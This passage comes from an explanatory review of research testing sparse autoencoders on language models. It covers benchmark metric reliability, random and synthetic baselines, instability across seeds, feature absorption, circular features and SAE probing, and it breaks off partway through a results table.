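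The metrics also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. Chanin measured agreement with *rank correlation*, which is +1 when two metrics rank the SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the four variants. Researchers can thus rely on SAEBench to distinguish very different designs, but progress usually comes in small steps, and whether a small change looks like an improvement often depends on which metric they choose.

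### What a partly random SAE can score

A fairer baseline for an SAE's score than random guessing is the score of an SAE that has been prevented from learning what the metric is supposed to detect. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and for almost any concept, some of them will correlate with it by chance. Comparing an accuracy of 0.72 on yes-or-no questions with the 0.50 expected from guessing can therefore overstate what the SAE has learned.

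*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* introduces three such baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, so only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the decoder's directions start out random and can move a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

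The researchers trained the baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. These are the average results over three seeds for one common design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random decoder with small changes | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
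| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the baseline with small changes scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Some of the baseline's latents corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is only loosely true. Its headline figures take the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't show equality either, because each SAE had only three seeds. The more important result is that many of the gaps are small. If sparse probing mainly measured whether training had found the right directions, fixing those directions at random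 should have lowered the score by far more than 0.03.

The baseline with small changes is also less random than it sounds, because a latent can still move part of the way towards a feature. *Sanity Checks* calculates that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature. But suppose a latent starts in a random direction *r*, at right angles to a feature *f*. It can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, which has a length of 1 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), a similarity of 0.8 to its start, as the rule requires, and a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a substantial match. *Sanity Checks* partly addresses this by testing a tighter limit of 0.95, which caps such a match at about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but sparse probing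 fell only to 0.637 and RAVEL only to 0.681.

### Metrics that ignore half of the SAE

Another experiment helps explain why a random decoder barely lowers some scores. Chanin took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent received some other latent's direction. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both metrics depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. RAVEL, which uses the decoder to change the model's behaviour, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

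An SAE could therefore score equally well on sparse probing and automated interpretability even if all its decoder directions were wrong, so high scores on these metrics can't support a claim that the directions match the model's own.

Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted so that about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE. It scored lower than the trained SAE on all six metrics, so the suite can at least detect an SAE that has learned nothing. The evidence from TPP is weak, however, because the gap was 0.044 and the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.029 over only three runs. On sparse probing with five latents, the random SAE scored 0.744 and the trained one 0.858. If guessing gives 0.50, the random SAE's improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the trained SAE's.

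RAVEL has a misleading zero point too. Its overall score averages how often an edit makes the intended change and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second, so it should score about 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an example from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One baseline SAE failed completely on two other measures, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on sparse probing. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, nearly as high as the fully trained SAE's 0.527.

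Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. *Sanity Checks* reports, citing Heap and colleagues (2025), that SAEs find features even in transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still receives real text, so its activations still vary with the words. A latent that responds to one word may be easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about that word. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect the structure of the text, so researchers need to compare against a random network before they attribute the latent to what the model has learned.

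Training the baselines in *Sanity Checks* takes little compute by the field's standards, since each SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Anyone proposing a new design should train all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds if possible, and measure the gap between the new design and the baselines on each metric separately. The baselines also show how well an SAE can score without having learned what researchers hope it has learned, which they would otherwise have to guess.

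### Tests with planted features

A metric could beat every random baseline and still rank good SAEs wrongly. To check the ranking, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes this possible by replacing the language model with a formula.

The formula has 16,384 planted features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce an activation, a program chooses which features are active (about 34 on average), gives each a strength, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. A few features are common and most are rare. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees modelled on categories such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together.

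An SAE is trained on these activations without the list of features, but researchers can compare its latents with the list afterwards. One measure, called *recovery* here, pairs each latent's direction with a different planted direction to maximize their total similarity, then averages the similarity across pairs. A second measure, F1, shows how reliably a latent is active when its feature is and inactive when it isn't. Both are 1 for a perfect SAE.

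These measures can show when a reconstruction score is misleading. The Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, taking whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It had the best explained variance of the five designs but did poorly on recovery and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. The SAE was using accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activations without learning the features.

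Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this synthetic data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so it could learn at most about a quarter of the features. He added a perfect oracle, an artificial SAE whose latents are the first 4,096 features on the list, which are generally the most common. Then he built synthetic versions of three metrics. A sparse probing task, for instance, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model.

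As a control, he also built tasks from the rarer features that the SAEs had no room for. An SAE's score on those tasks should have little to do with how well it learned the other features. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and recovery across the 35 trained SAEs. The three columns of numbers are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 latents in TPP and SCR.

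| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, control tasks | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does best. It can identify a bad SAE, but its main weakness is that it can hardly distinguish between good ones, because their scores are all close to the maximum. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

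TPP top-10 was unrelated to recovery. The correlation was higher with 500 latents removed, but it was higher still on the control tasks, so the metric seems to respond to something other than how well an SAE has learned its features. TPP top-500 scores also fell during training on Gemma, so that setting is hard to defend even with a correlation of +0.60.

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs got lower SCR scores, so the falling SCR scores at that setting on Gemma more likely came from a fault in the metric than from worsening SAEs. SCR top-10 had a respectable correlation of +0.65 across the 35 trained SAEs, but it gave the perfect oracle a lower score than 11 of them. The metric ranks ordinary SAEs roughly correctly but fails near perfection, so a team that kept raising its SCR score could eventually move away from the right answer.

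Chanin also tried three altered versions of the synthetic model. The correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from +0.90 on one to −0.10 on another, and he takes this as further proof that the metric is unreliable. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a correlation over five items can vary a lot by chance, so the oracle result is stronger evidence that the metric is unreliable.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP to judge SAEs, and finds sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he audited. His advice weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they led. It doesn't affect their lead on the other three, sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption, though he didn't audit feature absorption.

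### What the planted answers assume

Known answers don't always settle which design is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery and F1 on their synthetic model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on the same model, and Matryoshka SAEs came last on a similar measure of recovery at both sparsity settings. The teams used different training settings, and *Sanity Checks* averaged over the planted features instead of over matched pairs. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

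Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real models either. In the simpler synthetic test from *Sanity Checks* described earlier, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. But on real Gemma activations, TopK's partly random baselines came about as close to its fully trained version as the other designs' baselines came to theirs. *Sanity Checks* concludes that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data.

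The deeper limit is that researchers choose the right answer when they build the model. The synthetic data satisfies the first two links in the claim behind SAEs by construction, so the test can't check either one. A metric that rewarded SAEs for capturing circles, such as the one for the days of the week, might be useful on a real model, but this test couldn't show that because its data contains no circles. For the same reason, the test could pass a metric that rewarded SAEs for breaking circles into separate directions.

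Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that their model leaves things out, including phenomena nobody has thought of. They also accept that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. They defend their model as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for sparse sums of directions, so a design that fails on them is very unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument is persuasive for designs that fail, but passing the test doesn't establish that a design or a metric will also work on real activations.

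They also draw the stronger conclusion that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and not in the assumption of linear features, since SAEs fail even when that assumption holds. The experiment supports the claim that SAEs are faulty, but the assumption could also be wrong about real models. Part of the failure comes from the set-up. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give 16,384 features one latent each, so training rewards it for mixing them. The researchers chose this set-up deliberately because they believe that SAEs for real models are also too small, and they regard clean recovery under those conditions as the goal.

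In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and other researchers used an earlier source of known answers that relies less on a formula. They tested SAEs on language models trained on chess and Othello games. The activations come from trained networks, and researchers know where every piece is, so they can check whether a latent tracks a fact such as "there is a knight on F3". But the network may represent the board differently. For example, it might track "my pieces" and "your pieces" where the researchers' list has white and black. An SAE that correctly found the network's own units would then lose points.

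The right answer for a synthetic model is known by definition, but the model may not resemble a real network. Using a game model avoids this problem because it is a real network, though its answer key may be wrong. Building several synthetic models on rival assumptions would reduce the dependence on any one assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose this as future work, including models whose features form curves or surfaces instead of single directions. They also suggest comparing how SAEs train on each synthetic model with how they train on real language models. They expect scoring SAEs on curved features to be difficult, since there would no longer be one planted direction for each latent to match.

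## Testing whether sparse-autoencoder features are the model's own concepts

Researchers had good reasons to hope that SAEs find the concepts a model uses. Many latents respond to something a person can name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored automated descriptions of every latent in two SAEs. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Latents also affect what a model does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that setting a single latent to zero could sharply weaken Gemma-2-2B's preference for the correct first letter of a word. Researchers have also trained SAEs on large models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some hoped to use SAEs to list every feature in a model and then check that the model would never lie.

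This evidence could also come from latents that aren't the model's own units. SAEs find describable latents even in networks with random weights. Changing a latent that points only partly along a feature still changes that feature, so a causal effect doesn't show that the latent is a unit. Training an SAE on a frontier model shows only that the method is feasible at that size. Researchers therefore need tests that could show that the latents aren't the model's own units, and they have tried several.

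### Agreement between training runs

One of these tests compares SAEs that start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents and trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so the same feature could be latent 12 in one SAE and latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that matches latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each run.

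Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. The threshold for counting latents as shared isn't especially strict, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

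The unmatched latents tended to have worse descriptions, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the country-name concept.

Earlier results suggested much more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier findings that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement in SAEs with that older design and in SAEs with fewer latents. A shared seed can also create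 false agreement. All the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, so a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers may partly have been matching their common starting point.

### What the unstable latents are

Comparing two runs can show that latents differ, but it reveals little about which ones differ or why. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The reappearance rate is the fraction of those 95 SAEs with a match, so a latent matched in 76 of them has a rate of 0.8.

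The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This is less variation between runs than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models and sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't also require the encoder directions to match.

The unstable latents also mattered less to the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the SAE and measured how much both got worse. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable latents still did far more damage. The unstable latents mostly responded to the surface of the text, and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

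Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space rather than noise. In a four-dimensional space, for example, one SAE could have a latent along each axis, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Another could have four latents at right angles to one another whose entries are all 0.5 or −0.5, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Any latent from the first set has a similarity of at most 0.5 with any latent from the second, so none of them match, even though both sets span the same space.

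In GPT-2, the main directions covered by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. This evidence is suggestive, but unstable latents fill 59–65% of the available dimensions by one measure of effective dimensionality (stable latents fill about 80%), so the regions covered by two SAEs' unstable latents would overlap a good deal by chance.

In a small synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 features in general directions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since the researchers had planted those 20 themselves, the inconsistency came from SAE training and not from the lack of a privileged set of features.

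### Whether better training fixes the disagreement

Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also found cases where reconstruction seemed finished but the decoders were hardly more alike than random ones. A researcher who watches only the reconstruction error would stop training long before the latents had settled.

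But more training doesn't remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased their training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

The SAE's design makes a larger difference. With a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, an SAE with about 62 active latents per token had only 0.3% unstable latents and 81% stable ones. But it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents of many SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly training the result. This method requires many training runs and leaves out rarer concepts that appear in only some of the SAEs.

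In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should measure consistency routinely and that good design choices can achieve it. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Their measure averages the similarity between matched latents, so 0.80 doesn't mean 80% of the latents are the same. For example, if three-quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.30, the average would also be about 0.80.

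Consistency is useful evidence because it can be low even when other measures are high. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, nearly all the stable latents disappeared, but many latents still had high-scoring descriptions.

### Larger dictionaries and latents made of parts

Another way to look for a privileged set of features is to make the dictionary larger and see whether its features stop changing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity separately, mostly on GPT-2.

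A method called *stitching* tests completeness by adding latents one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the study used similarity as a shortcut, treating a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

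By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE seems to have had no good way to represent the phrase.

Nobody expected 768 latents to capture all of GPT-2's features, so missing some at that size isn't damaging on its own. But Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep separate, so researchers can't simply enlarge an SAE until nothing new appears. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and a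 blue square would activate only one. Sparsity favours the combined latents, as it did with the positive and negative amounts earlier.

Leask and colleagues tested how common such combinations are by training a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE reconstructed each latent's direction from about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

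The results show that many latents have meaningful parts, but the model may not use those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so its breakdown leaves out nearly half of what distinguishes them. The model could also have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany because the concepts are related, and the meta-SAE would still split it up. To find out whether the model uses the parts or a separate unit, researchers could apply the intervention test described earlier for "negative" to "scientist".

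Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a dictionary that is both complete and atomic. They studied two language models, did not test very large SAEs, and say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. The evidence that making SAEs larger won't find canonical units is stronger than the evidence that no such units exist.

### Feature splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They count a split when a classifier for "starts with L" trained on two latents instead of one improves its F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting is inconvenient but fairly harmless, because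 someone who finds both latents still has the whole concept.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. A latent that seems to represent a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Most words with S then produce the activation (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1). Use the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' toy model, where the general feature is active 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE could represent these features in either of the following ways:

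| | Correct latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latent values for other S words (20% of the time) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values for "short" (5% of the time) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of latent values | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The absorbing version has a smaller penalty, so it has the lower loss however small the penalty's weight is. An ordinary encoder can produce this version, because the first latent only needs the encoder weights (1, −1), which give 1 for most S words and 0 for "short". The latent's decoder direction is still exactly "starts with S", so a researcher who checked only the direction would not notice that the latent fails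 to fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four known features, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature implied another, the SAE showed absorption: its latent for the implied feature stayed off whenever the first feature was active, and the first feature's latent represented both. Few of these known features were active at once and each had its own direction, so the error can only come from SAE training.

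The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Another latent, which responds to that word, had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the feature. Setting this second latent to zero had by far the largest effect on whether the model gave the correct letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. This is good evidence that the model uses the general direction even for "short", although the SAE assigns it to another latent.

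They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. The measure covers only spelling, where researchers know the right answer for every word. Absorption would be more serious for deception, where nobody has a list of right answers, because a latent could seem to detect deception in every case a researcher examined but fail to activate in some other cases. Newer designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) are meant to learn the hierarchy directly.

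### Days of the week

As mentioned earlier, the days of the week may be an exception to the first link in the SAE claim. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle. It also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. With seven evenly spaced days, moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

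An SAE can reconstruct this circle, taken to have a radius of 1, in several ways. Four latents that point east, north, west and south can reproduce any point on it with at most two active. Seven latents, one for each day, can reproduce the seven days with one active at a time. The penalty sum, averaged over the week, is about 1.27 for the compass latents and 1 for the day latents, so training favours the day latents if the dictionary has room for them. Each day latent would be easy to interpret and the reconstruction would be perfect, but no single latent would show that Sunday comes before Monday, because that information would exist only in the angles between the latents' directions.

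In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent curved arrangements like this one, which they call *manifolds*. An SAE could *capture* a curve with a small fixed group of latents, like the compass points. It could *shatter* the curve into separate pieces, like the seven days, or *dilute* it across many overlapping latents, so that no small group describes the whole curve and no latent has a region to itself.

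They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, where concepts such as temperature, age and colour also formed curves, and kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs mostly diluted the curves, using many more latents to reconstruct a curve than it has dimensions. In the case of calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these latents would have little chance of discovering a timeline.

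But the circle of days may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses the points between two days. If the circle represents continuous time, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday might mean late on Wednesday. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a different direction, one that separates early from late, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

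They also moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. It changed smoothly only when they intervened in a layer near the output. After they removed the shift that a sentence gives to all seven days, the activations from ordinary web text formed seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent for each day has the right units and misses only their arrangement. They also cite newer work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use the circle in its calculations. This makes the earlier arithmetic result weaker evidence of how models generally work.

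The staircase evidence depends on a model reacting less to small changes around activations it normally produces, and Gupta and colleagues call this assumption uncertain. Days of the week also have only seven values, so they may be the concept least likely to fill a continuous circle. Temperature or colour would be a better test. A curve drawn through a few points looks continuous whatever the model does between them, so researchers need to intervene between those points before they call the curve a feature.

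### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an SAE had found nearly all of a model's features, the error left in its reconstructions might be harmless noise. In 2024, Gurnee tested this by replacing GPT-2's activations with either an SAE's reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

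Missing features may explain part of the difference Gurnee found. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error mostly points in directions that matter little to the model. An SAE that has missed some features makes errors along directions the model uses, so those errors should do more damage. On this reading, Gurnee's result also shows that two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can lose very different information.

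*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites Gurnee's result and examines the error itself. A simple linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of the variation in its length, from the original activation. Larger SAEs also mostly fail on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. These patterns would not appear if the error were noise. The paper suggests that the part the formula can't predict may differ in kind and include error that the SAE itself introduces.

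The error therefore contains structure that current SAEs miss. Missing single-direction features, curved features and encoder faults could all contribute to it. Researchers could separate these causes by adding candidate features to the dictionary and measuring how much of the damage to the model's predictions each one repairs.

### Several valid descriptions

Many SAE researchers would accept these results but reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to disagree when concepts are curved, because different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. They attribute much of the negative evidence about SAEs to the mistake of reading latents one at a time. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat an SAE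 as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

People can describe a point by its distances east and north or by an angle and a distance. Neither description is the real one, but both are valid because each converts exactly into the other. Researchers can check whether two SAEs are related in the same way by testing whether groups of latents from one can be rewritten in terms of the other, and whether both then predict the same effects when someone changes the model's activations.

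Some of the disagreement between SAEs would probably pass this test. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found allow partial translation between seeds, and a split latent translates easily into its parts. The smaller SAE that lacked "make sure" would fail because it has lost information. Absorption is an intermediate case. Nothing is missing from the reconstruction, and a researcher who knew about the "short" latent could correct for it, but one who relied only on the "starts with S" latent would be wrong about the model.

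This reply weakens the original claim considerably. If only groups of latents carry over from one SAE to another, the individual latents aren't the model's own concepts. Most metrics researchers use to compare SAEs score individual latents.

### Rival units

Other researchers have kept the sparse dictionary but trained it for a different purpose. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists several of these alternatives. A *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from its input, so its units describe a step of computation instead of a stored state. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several layers or models together. End-to-end training requires the dictionary to preserve the model's final output, which directly addresses the kind of error Gurnee found.

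Bhalla and colleagues go further and propose that the basic units are whole geometric objects, such as circles or curves. They looked for these objects in an existing SAE by finding latents that are active together either more or less often than expected from their individual frequencies. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, whereas the similarity of the latents' directions was a poor guide. They call this method a workaround because the groups are hard to separate when the SAE has diluted a curve.

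*Parameter decomposition* leaves activations aside and splits the network's weights into components, of which the model should need only a few for any one input. A further approach abandons fixed dictionaries and trains a language model to describe an activation in words. Each of these proposals makes a prediction that researchers could check against the others:

| Proposed unit | What should happen if the model uses it |
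|---|---|
| Single direction (SAE latent) | Adding the direction has the same effect in every context |
| Transcoder unit | Changing the unit predicts how the layer's output changes, including on unfamiliar inputs |
| Curve or other geometric object | Points between known examples produce intermediate behaviour |
| Component of the weights | Removing it disables one mechanism wherever the model uses it and leaves the rest intact |
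| Description in words | It predicts behaviour that a reader couldn't have guessed from the input text |

The last condition matters because an activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A describer could reconstruct the text and say something plausible about it without reporting anything about the model's own processing. Researchers can guard against this by giving the same text to a second describer that never sees the activation, and counting only the predictions on which the two describers differ.

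A model may use all of these units, storing some properties as single directions and others as curves, while components of its weights operate on both. In the fairest comparison, researchers would choose the interventions in advance and use each method to predict the results, with the same number of units and the same computing power. If directions gave better predictions for some concepts and curves for others, researchers would have to choose the unit separately for each concept, and no single SAE score could measure how much of the model they had described correctly.

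## Testing the method on the job it is meant for

Researchers can find out whether SAEs are useful before anyone has settled which units a language model uses. They choose a job people already want done, such as spotting harmful requests, and compare an SAE with the tools they would otherwise use. This tests the last of the four links in the SAE claim, that the dictionary helps safety work.

### What makes the comparison fair

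The test task should matter to people who have no interest in SAEs. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind looked for tasks they could describe without mentioning interpretability. "Detect users who want help doing harm" meets this standard, but "find a latent for harm" doesn't, because only SAEs can be used for it.

The simple methods also need as much effort as the new one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising during one project until the team searched hard for a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. The team wanted SAEs to do better, so it could easily have stopped at the promising result.

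Researchers should decide how to measure success, and how to choose between versions of a method, before they see the test results. Suppose they try 20 equally good SAEs on a test where scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will on average score about 0.037 above its true level. If they try only one version of an equally good baseline, the best SAE will usually seem to beat it. The usual remedy is to choose the version using one set of data (the validation set) and score it on another that wasn't used to make the choice.

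It also matters whether the job involves a known concept. A company with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a classifier to detect them, but an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has to discover the concept first. An SAE could fail at detecting known concepts and still be good at discovering unknown ones.

### Probing with 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on known concepts. They reasoned that if latents match concepts, a classifier that uses only a few latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones.

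They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE classifier, they used sparse probing, as described earlier, with 16 or 128 latents. They also trained five baselines, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on the raw activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

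The team then tested what a practitioner would gain by adding SAEs to an existing set of methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAEs among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAEs. Adding an option can lower the test score because the method that scores best on validation data may do worse on test data.

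Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding them |
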